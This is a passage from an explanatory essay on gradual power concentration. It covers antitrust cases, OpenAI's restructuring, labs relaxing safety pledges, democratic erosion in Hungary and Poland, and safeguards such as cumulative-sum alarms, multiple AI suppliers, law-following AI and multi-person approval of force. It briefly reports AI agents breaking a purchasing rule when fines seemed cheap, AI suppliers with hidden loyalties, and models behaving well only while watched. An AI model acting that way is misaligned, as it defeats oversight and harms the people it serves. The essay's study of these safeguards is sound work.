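A company can also build a dominant position through purchases that are each too small to block. US merger guidelines treat a merger in a highly concentrated market as a concern if it adds more than 100 points to the concentration index. Suppose a company with 30% of such a market buys twenty rivals with 1% each, one at a time. The first purchase adds 60 points and the last adds 98, so none exceeds 100. By the end, the company has half the market and the index has risen by 1,580 points.

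The 2023 version of the guidelines addressed this by telling officials they may examine a series of purchases as a whole. But companies do not have to report many of their smaller acquisitions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in 2021 that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made 616 unreported acquisitions worth at least $1 million each between 2010 and 2019.

Lawsuits against companies that are already dominant take years. Google paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices, spending $26.3 billion in 2021. The FTC could have objected early, but in 2013 it closed an investigation of Google's search business without suing. The Justice Department sued in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google, which handled about 90% of general searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly.

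By the time Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025, generative AI had changed the case. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused, partly because well-funded AI companies now looked better able to challenge Google than any traditional search engine had been for years. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying to be the default search engine. That December he limited default deals to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026, more than five years after the lawsuit began.

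Mehta also extended the remedies because of AI. The ban on exclusive deals covers Google's Gemini assistant, so Google cannot use the same contracts to shut rivals out of the market for AI assistants. The court acted before Gemini was dominant in any market, which courts rarely do in competition cases. It could do so only because Google had already lost a case about search.

The FTC's case against Meta failed. Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC reviewed the Instagram deal and let it go ahead. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue, so it would have been hard to show that the purchase would harm competition. The FTC sued in December 2020, and Judge James Boasberg ruled against it in November 2025 because it had not proved that Meta had a current monopoly, which the law required regardless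 of whether Meta had one in the past.

The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family. But by 2025, only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram, went to looking at friends' posts. Most of the rest went to videos from strangers that AI systems had picked. Boasberg therefore counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, and in that larger market Meta no longer had a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

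These rulings support sceptics who expect new technology to undermine dominant companies faster than courts can. The sceptics may be right, since TikTok did take users from Meta, and new rivals had weakened Standard Oil before its break-up. But when a company takes over a market gradually, the market will probably have changed by the time of the trial, and the company can argue that the next new technology will solve the problem. In the invented democracy, a case as slow as Google's that began in 2033 would reach remedies in 2038, a year before parliament extended the suppliers' contracts.

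### Promises that companies make to themselves

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 so that its research would not have to make money for investors. In 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. The non-profit's board could have refused to create the company, but it agreed that donations would not be enough.

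OpenAI's board made its most serious objection in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees, who had been offered jobs at Microsoft, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff, so this time employees' power to refuse overrode the board that was supposed to provide restraint.

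In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the non-profit's control, arguing that investors wanted ordinary shares. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk objected, as did the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have legal authority over charities' assets. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in charge. The restructuring went ahead that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and received 26% of the shares, but the restructuring removed the cap on profits.

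The attorneys general did better than the board partly because OpenAI couldn't replace them or proceed without their consent. They also had one large transaction to judge, on a known date. If OpenAI had instead raised the cap a little every year, it is hard to say when they would have stepped in.

Losing the cap matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily rich. Suppose the old caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company paid its owners $500 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the cap but would now get $130 billion from a 26% stake. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the cap but would now get $1.3 trillion. The new arrangement is better for the non-profit up to a total payout of about $1.35 trillion and increasingly worse above that. The cap existed for very large payouts like the one in the second case. The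 non-profit is also due extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the difference.

No outside official has a similar veto over the laboratories' safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

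Google dropped a promise that relates more directly to power. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a military contract, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Its executives pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Employees objected again, without success.

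Each of these reasons is plausible alone, but they refer to one another. If every laboratory may relax its standards when a competitor does, standards can fall a long way without any laboratory choosing the final level. Revisions can also tighten a policy. Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it was sure the model needed them, and it has since added its 14-day wait.

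California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. But a company can still legally lower its standards if it explains why. Anyone auditing a framework should therefore compare it with the first version as well as the previous one.

### What opponents can do with the time

Taking power in many steps gives opponents many chances to stop it. If courts have a 20% chance of blocking each of ten laws, there is only an 11% chance that all ten survive. But on average eight would survive, which may be enough to take power.

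Bermeo thinks gradual erosion is still preferable to the coups it has largely replaced, because it leaves some institutions able to correct the others, and voters can take power back as long as elections are partly competitive. Her examples, from late 2015, were Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a large majority in the legislature, and Ecuador, where President Rafael Correa had said he would not run again. Ecuador's next government restored presidential term limits, but Venezuela's government stripped the legislature of its powers, and Nord and colleagues now place the country among the least democratic in the world.

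More recent cases are encouraging. Ten of the 18 countries that Nord and colleagues count as becoming more democratic are reversing an earlier decline, including Brazil and Poland. According to the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Corrales*, the political scientist Javier Corrales argues that erosion need not end in settled authoritarian rule and that an organised opposition can compete even in rigged elections.

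*Democracy in trouble* pairs democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that did not. In those that survived, the leader made serious mistakes and lost office. Such mistakes are a weak safeguard, but slow change gives leaders more time to make them. If a leader needs 16 years and has a 10% chance of making a disastrous mistake each year, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period is about one in five.

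In 2024 Hungary's president resigned over a pardon in a child-abuse case, and Péter Magyar, an insider in Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, publicly broke with it. n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026) reports that Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats on 12 April 2026. The electoral system magnified Tisza's victory, as it had Fidesz's earlier ones. Anyone reading Hungary's democracy scores a month before the election would have had little reason to think that voters could still remove the government.

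With more than two-thirds of the seats, Magyar could change the constitution as freely as Orbán had. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which in practice bars Orbán from returning. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) calls this a first, symbolic step. In July parliament set age limits for constitutional judges and restricted how long its members can serve. The July amendment also aimed to remove the president, whom critics regard as an Orbán loyalist, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Many Hungarians support the reversal, but *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) reports that analysts fear a backlash. They have some reason to worry, because Magyar's party can rewrite the constitution within months, so it restrains him no more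 than it restrained Orbán.

Poland's voters voted out their ruling party sooner than Hungary's did, but their new government has been able to undo much less. The Law and Justice party governed from 2015 without enough seats to amend the constitution, so it remade the courts through ordinary laws. Eight years later, in October 2023, three opposition groups together won a majority, but they had 248 seats and needed 276 to override a presidential veto. Law and Justice's ally Andrzej Duda remained president until 2025, when voters chose another candidate backed by the party. Much of the judicial system is still in dispute.

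In both countries, soldiers and officials accepted the result and worked for the winners. A new government can replace ministers within days and, with enough votes, judges within months, but replacing the AI systems that run its ministries could take far longer. In the invented democracy, it would have taken four years, a full term of Hungary's parliament.

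## How to build safeguards that work without a sudden jump

Safeguards can deal with slow change by tracking the total of many small gains in power, or by applying at all times, however fast power is growing. Both kinds need someone to run them, and a body strong enough to break up others' power may gather too much of its own.

### Adding up small gains

Suppose a company's share of a country's AI computing capacity starts at 30% and rises by 2 points a year. An alarm set for a 5-point rise in a single year never goes off. An alarm set for a 40% share goes off in year 5. An alarm that subtracts 0.5 points from each year's growth, adds up the rest, and is set for a total of 6 points goes off in year 4.

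| Year | Share | Running total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | |
| 1 | 32% | 1.5 | |
| 2 | 34% | 3.0 | |
| 3 | 36% | 4.5 | |
| 4 | 38% | 6.0 | Running total |
| 5 | 40% | 7.5 | Fixed limit |

Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and factories have used it for decades. If x<sub>t</sub> is the rise in year t and k is the allowance for normal growth, the total is

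C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − k)

The total never falls below zero, so a few years of lost share cannot offset a company's later rapid rise. Bourazas (2026) recommends in *Statistical Process Control* setting the allowance at half the rise one wants to catch. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a rise of 1 point a year.

A regulator also needs the fixed limit, because the running total never rises for a company that gains exactly 0.5 points a year, even though that company would go from 30% to the 40% limit in 20 years. The running total is more useful for a company that starts small. If a company's share rises from 10% by 2 points a year, the running total still triggers after four years, while the fixed limit takes 15. The extra time is valuable because RAND's simulations suggested that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully.

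### How many false alarms to accept

Real market shares fluctuate, so a running total sometimes reaches its limit by chance. A higher limit reduces these false alarms but delays real ones. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) measured this trade-off with records of newborn babies in poor condition at a Bristol hospital. For first-time mothers, the lower of two limits gave a false alarm about once every 1,730 births and took about 710 births to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a poor result. Raising the limit by half cut false alarms to one every 4,420 births but increased the time to detection to 1,300 births. A regulator with one market-share figure a year would have far less data, so it should collect figures quarterly or monthly.

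Monitoring more things also produces more false alarms. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) examines a system that tracked deaths at about 135 English hospital trusts for 122 conditions and procedures. Each pairing of a trust with a condition or procedure had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per year, so chance could explain up to 49 of the 255 alerts over about three years. At the same rate, a regulator that followed 200 AI companies on ten measures would get two false alarms a year.

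The hospital system's alerts helped start the investigation that uncovered severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital. The risk of death also fell by 61% on average in the nine months after an alert. But Cecil and colleagues could not tell whether the alerts caused this, because unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway.

An alarm should therefore trigger an inquiry rather than a penalty. Whoever defines the market and sets the limit could protect a friendly company or harass a rival. Publishing the data and setting the rules in advance would let outsiders repeat the calculation.

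### Showing a slow trend as yes or no

People may also ignore an alarm if the graph behind it looks dull. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) tested a way to make slow trends easier to see. Participants saw either the winter temperatures of a fictional town or a record of whether its lake had frozen each year. Both showed equally strong trends, but people who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more.

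In the main experiments, which had 799 participants, people who saw yes-or-no data gave ratings 0.40 standard deviations higher on average than people who saw temperatures, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 66% of the people who saw yes-or-no data gave a higher rating than the average person who saw temperatures. *Informing the Boiling Frog* also reports follow-up experiments with 398 people, in which those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift and agreed more about when it happened, even though the underlying trend was gradual.

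A government auditor could use the same format by asking every year whether each ministry could replace its main AI supplier within six months. In the invented democracy, the answer would change from yes to no before 2031, while the number of months needed would rise so gradually that few people would notice. The researchers have not tested whether such displays make people act. The format is easy to abuse because a carefully chosen cut-off can make a trivial change look like a crisis, so auditors should publish the number of months next to the yes or no.

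### Powers and contracts that expire

An expiry date on a power forces its supporters to win a new vote to keep it. Suppose two chambers and a president must all agree to pass a law, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing. They would repeal a permanent power 12.5% of the time. If the power expired unless they renewed it, it would end 87.5% of the time.

Parliaments have long used time limits to check rulers with armies. In 1689 the English Parliament banned a standing army in peacetime without its consent, and passed a law on military discipline that lasted only months. Kings then had to return to Parliament almost every year to renew it. The American Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time.

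When expiry dates fail, it is usually because legislatures renew the powers routinely. In 2001 the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two had allowed the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That power was due to expire in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline helped because opponents had learned of the programme and had enough votes to prevent a routine renewal.

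Expiry dates on contracts work only if the customer can switch suppliers. In the invented democracy, three-year contracts signed in 2039 would have come up for renewal in 2042 and 2045. The government elected in 2043 could have let them expire in 2045, but switching took four years, so it would probably have renewed them. Short contracts also cost more, because suppliers have less time to recover their investment.

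A government could abuse expiry dates by letting the checks on its own power lapse. The American law that provided for independent counsels to investigate senior officials expired in 1999. Expiry dates suit emergency powers and supply contracts much better than they suit courts, auditors and regulators.

### Several suppliers for government AI

A government that can change AI suppliers quickly has less to fear from any one of them. Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their AI with systems from several independent companies, partly to guard against secret loyalties. Systems from different companies could also monitor one another.

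NASA's experience shows that a spare supplier can work as insurance, but is expensive. In 2014 the agency hired both Boeing, for up to $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for up to $2.6 billion, to carry astronauts. When Boeing's capsule had thruster problems in 2024, NASA sent it back empty and brought its two astronauts home with SpaceX. There is no comparable evidence for government AI yet.

More suppliers can also give a saboteur more ways in. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of having hidden loyalties. Using three suppliers instead of one raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 10% to 27%, but lowers the chance that all are compromised to 0.1%. A government benefits from using three only if no single system can do serious harm without the others. The benefit also shrinks if the suppliers use the same underlying model or rent from the same cloud company. A ministry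 could test how independent it is of any one supplier by moving a tenth of its work to another supplier every year and recording how long the move takes.

Having several AI suppliers gives the government more power over each company, which can be good or bad. After Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance, for example, the Department of War turned to other companies. Several suppliers therefore protect citizens only if the law also limits what the government may ask any of them to do.

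### Wide access to strong models

Sharing strong models makes it harder for one group to have capabilities nobody else can match, but it may also help terrorists and criminals. Forethought proposes setting access separately for each capability. The public would usually get AI that helps with strategy. People who secure critical systems would get powerful hacking tools first, so they could fix weaknesses. Military capabilities would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee them.

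The risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people have access to a dangerous model. If each holder has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, the annual chance of a disaster is 0.1% with 100 holders and almost 100% with a million. Giving access to 100 auditors, legislators and independent laboratories could therefore prevent a monopoly at little risk, as long as they protect the model from theft.

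Some people would accept more concentration for the sake of safety. A sole developer would face no competitive pressure to cut corners, and fewer people could misuse the technology. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously but replies that regulation and international agreements can also reduce these risks. A struggle to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless.

Access to AI models is a weak remedy for concentrated power if people cannot afford to use them. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that profiting from open models still takes capital, and that the best closed models may stay ahead.

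### AI systems trained to obey the law

Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders because they fear prison or believe in the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use AI agents that refuse such orders too. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their bosses without this limit.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner, who then suffers permanent eye damage. The prisoner can sue the warden under American civil-rights law. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because that law allows suits only against "persons" and the state may be immune. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a weaker deterrent for government AI than for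 officials. Few participants at the conference described in the paper disputed this.

Governments could instead ban AI from sensitive work. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt this would be wise in general, because citizens would miss out on better services and officials may need AI to supervise private AI systems. A government might also abandon the ban once foreign rivals had automated.

Telling a model about a law does not ensure that it obeys. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models.

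The prompt's wording had a large effect on compliance. Ten of the models always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was one of them, but its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The model seems to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Pressure from managers to save money also caused many violations.

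In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so a reviewer reading that reasoning could have found most of them. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. The rule was also in the prompt, whereas O'Keefe and his co-authors want obedience built into the model. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on instructions alone, but weak evidence about what better training could achieve.

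Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that training might only teach a model to behave while someone is watching. Inspectors would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends testing models regularly and publishing model specifications, which describe how a model should behave.

Someone also has to decide what the law means. Participants at the workshop asked whether AI should follow a law's literal words or its purpose, and whether perfect enforcement is desirable even for traffic laws. If a justice ministry answered these questions for every government AI system, it could suddenly change how the whole state behaved. Some participants suggested that the systems should predict what independent courts would decide, which would be safer as long as the courts stayed independent.

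Law-following AI would protect better against a coup than against a gradual, lawful loss of control. Every step in the invented democracy was legal, so law-following systems would have carried out all of them. Governments can also change the law before they act, as Hungary's did. AI agents may even help write and enforce the laws meant to restrain them, according to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026).

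### Human approval for the use of force

Forethought recommends that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a veto for judges.

Suppose each official has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and a 95% chance of approving a lawful one, and they decide independently.

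| Approval needed | Illegal orders approved | Lawful orders approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 95% |
| All three officials | 0.8% | 86% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 99% |

Requiring all three officials to approve an order stops nearly every illegal order but also blocks one lawful order in seven, which could be disastrous during an attack. It would also let any one official demand favours in return for approval. Requiring only two of the three avoids most of these problems but lets through many more illegal orders. A country might require all three for using force against its own people, where delay is less dangerous, and two for defence against a foreign attack.

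Nobody has tested rules requiring several people to approve the use of AI-controlled forces, but nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. American missile crews need at least two officers to launch, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval, so the rule does little to restrain the president. Approval rules for AI-controlled forces would have the same weakness if one leader could dismiss all the approvers. Different bodies should appoint the approvers, and the person giving the order should not be able to replace them.

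They also need time to think. An official who has to approve 600 strikes in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each.

### Advance duties on dominant firms

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules for large technology companies without first requiring proof that they broke competition law. It normally covers a company with EU sales of at least €7.5 billion a year or a market value of at least €75 billion. The company must also run a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These companies, which the Act calls "gatekeepers", may not rank their own products above rivals', and they must let people change default apps and take their data elsewhere.

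These limits work during slow growth because they depend on a company's size and reach, and they take effect faster than a lawsuit. The European Commission named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023, and their duties began six months later. The American case against Google's search business took nearly five years to reach remedies. But speed does not guarantee results: when the Commission issued its first fines in April 2025, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, both companies disputed them.

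The Act also has drawbacks for users. Apple delayed some AI features in the EU in 2024 and blamed the new rules. The Act also gives the Commission a lot of power, because the Commission names the gatekeepers, investigates them and can fine them up to 10% of worldwide sales. Companies can appeal to the EU's courts, which limits that power. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, appealed and lost in 2024.

The Act's list of services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not generative AI as a separate category. The Act also protects businesses and consumers more than democracy. A similar law for government AI could require any supplier that handles more than 30% of a ministry's work to keep that work in a form that competitors can take over.

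### Collective bargaining over data

AI companies need articles, research and records of human work, but one writer who withholds a book has almost no effect on them. Vincent and colleagues want people who produce information to negotiate as groups. These groups could bargain over payment, how AI companies may use the data, and what the companies must report.

The argument is that because information is cheap to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever has the capital to process it. Groups of suppliers could demand more by withholding their information together, but competition law may treat a joint price as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to exempt such groups from that law.

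They don't test their proposal, but disputes over news show what might happen. In 2021 Australia passed a law to make large platforms pay publishers. Meta blocked news there for about a week, then signed deals after the government softened the law. In 2024 it said it would not renew them. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta blocked news there instead of paying. Publishers had little leverage because Meta could do without their news. Specialists should have more leverage if they produce new data that AI companies cannot replace.

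A successful group could itself become a monopoly. If one organisation controlled most medical research, it could keep prices high and shut out small developers. Letting several groups represent each profession and requiring them to offer small developers the same terms as large ones would reduce this danger, though the groups would lose some bargaining power.

### Wider ownership of capital

If AI moves income from workers to owners, making more people owners would let them share the gains, though the sums may be smaller than people hope. A tenth of Nvidia's current annual profit of $261 billion, divided equally among Americans, comes to about $77 each. Shared ownership would have to cover much more of the economy to replace lost wages.

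It also matters who casts the votes attached to the shares. A national fund could pay everyone a dividend while giving ministers control over large companies. Individual accounts avoid this only if savers do not leave the votes to their fund managers. Savers could choose among several voting advisers, though many might never do so.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment account since 1982, which shows that such a scheme can last for decades. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis.

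In 1992, Russia tried to spread ownership quickly by giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies, but many people sold theirs cheaply. After insider deals and rigged auctions later in the decade, a few tycoons controlled much of Russian industry. Temporary limits on selling could slow this kind of concentration, but they would also stop poor families from selling when they most need the money.

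### When a remedy backfires

80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. Talking about the danger could also prompt ambitious people to try to seize power, or start a race to do so first. The organization prefers work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency, to detailed plans of how a takeover might happen.

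A powerful leader might also remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts this but argues that governments cannot change a supplier's terms by themselves, and that removing other safeguards would provoke resistance. The Anthropic dispute weakens the argument about contracts, because a government can punish a supplier that refuses to change its terms. Forethought argues more convincingly that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent some attempts.

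### A checklist for any proposal

1. Would it take effect if the economy grew by 2% every year and nothing dramatic happened?
2. Would it act while people could still change suppliers, win a strike or remove the government?
3. Who can switch it off, and would they gain by doing so?
4. What new power does it create, and who can take that power away?
5. Does it spread a dangerous capability, and to how many people?
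6. Has it worked anywhere, and did the people it restrained still have a way around it?
7. Who pays for it, and can small companies afford it?
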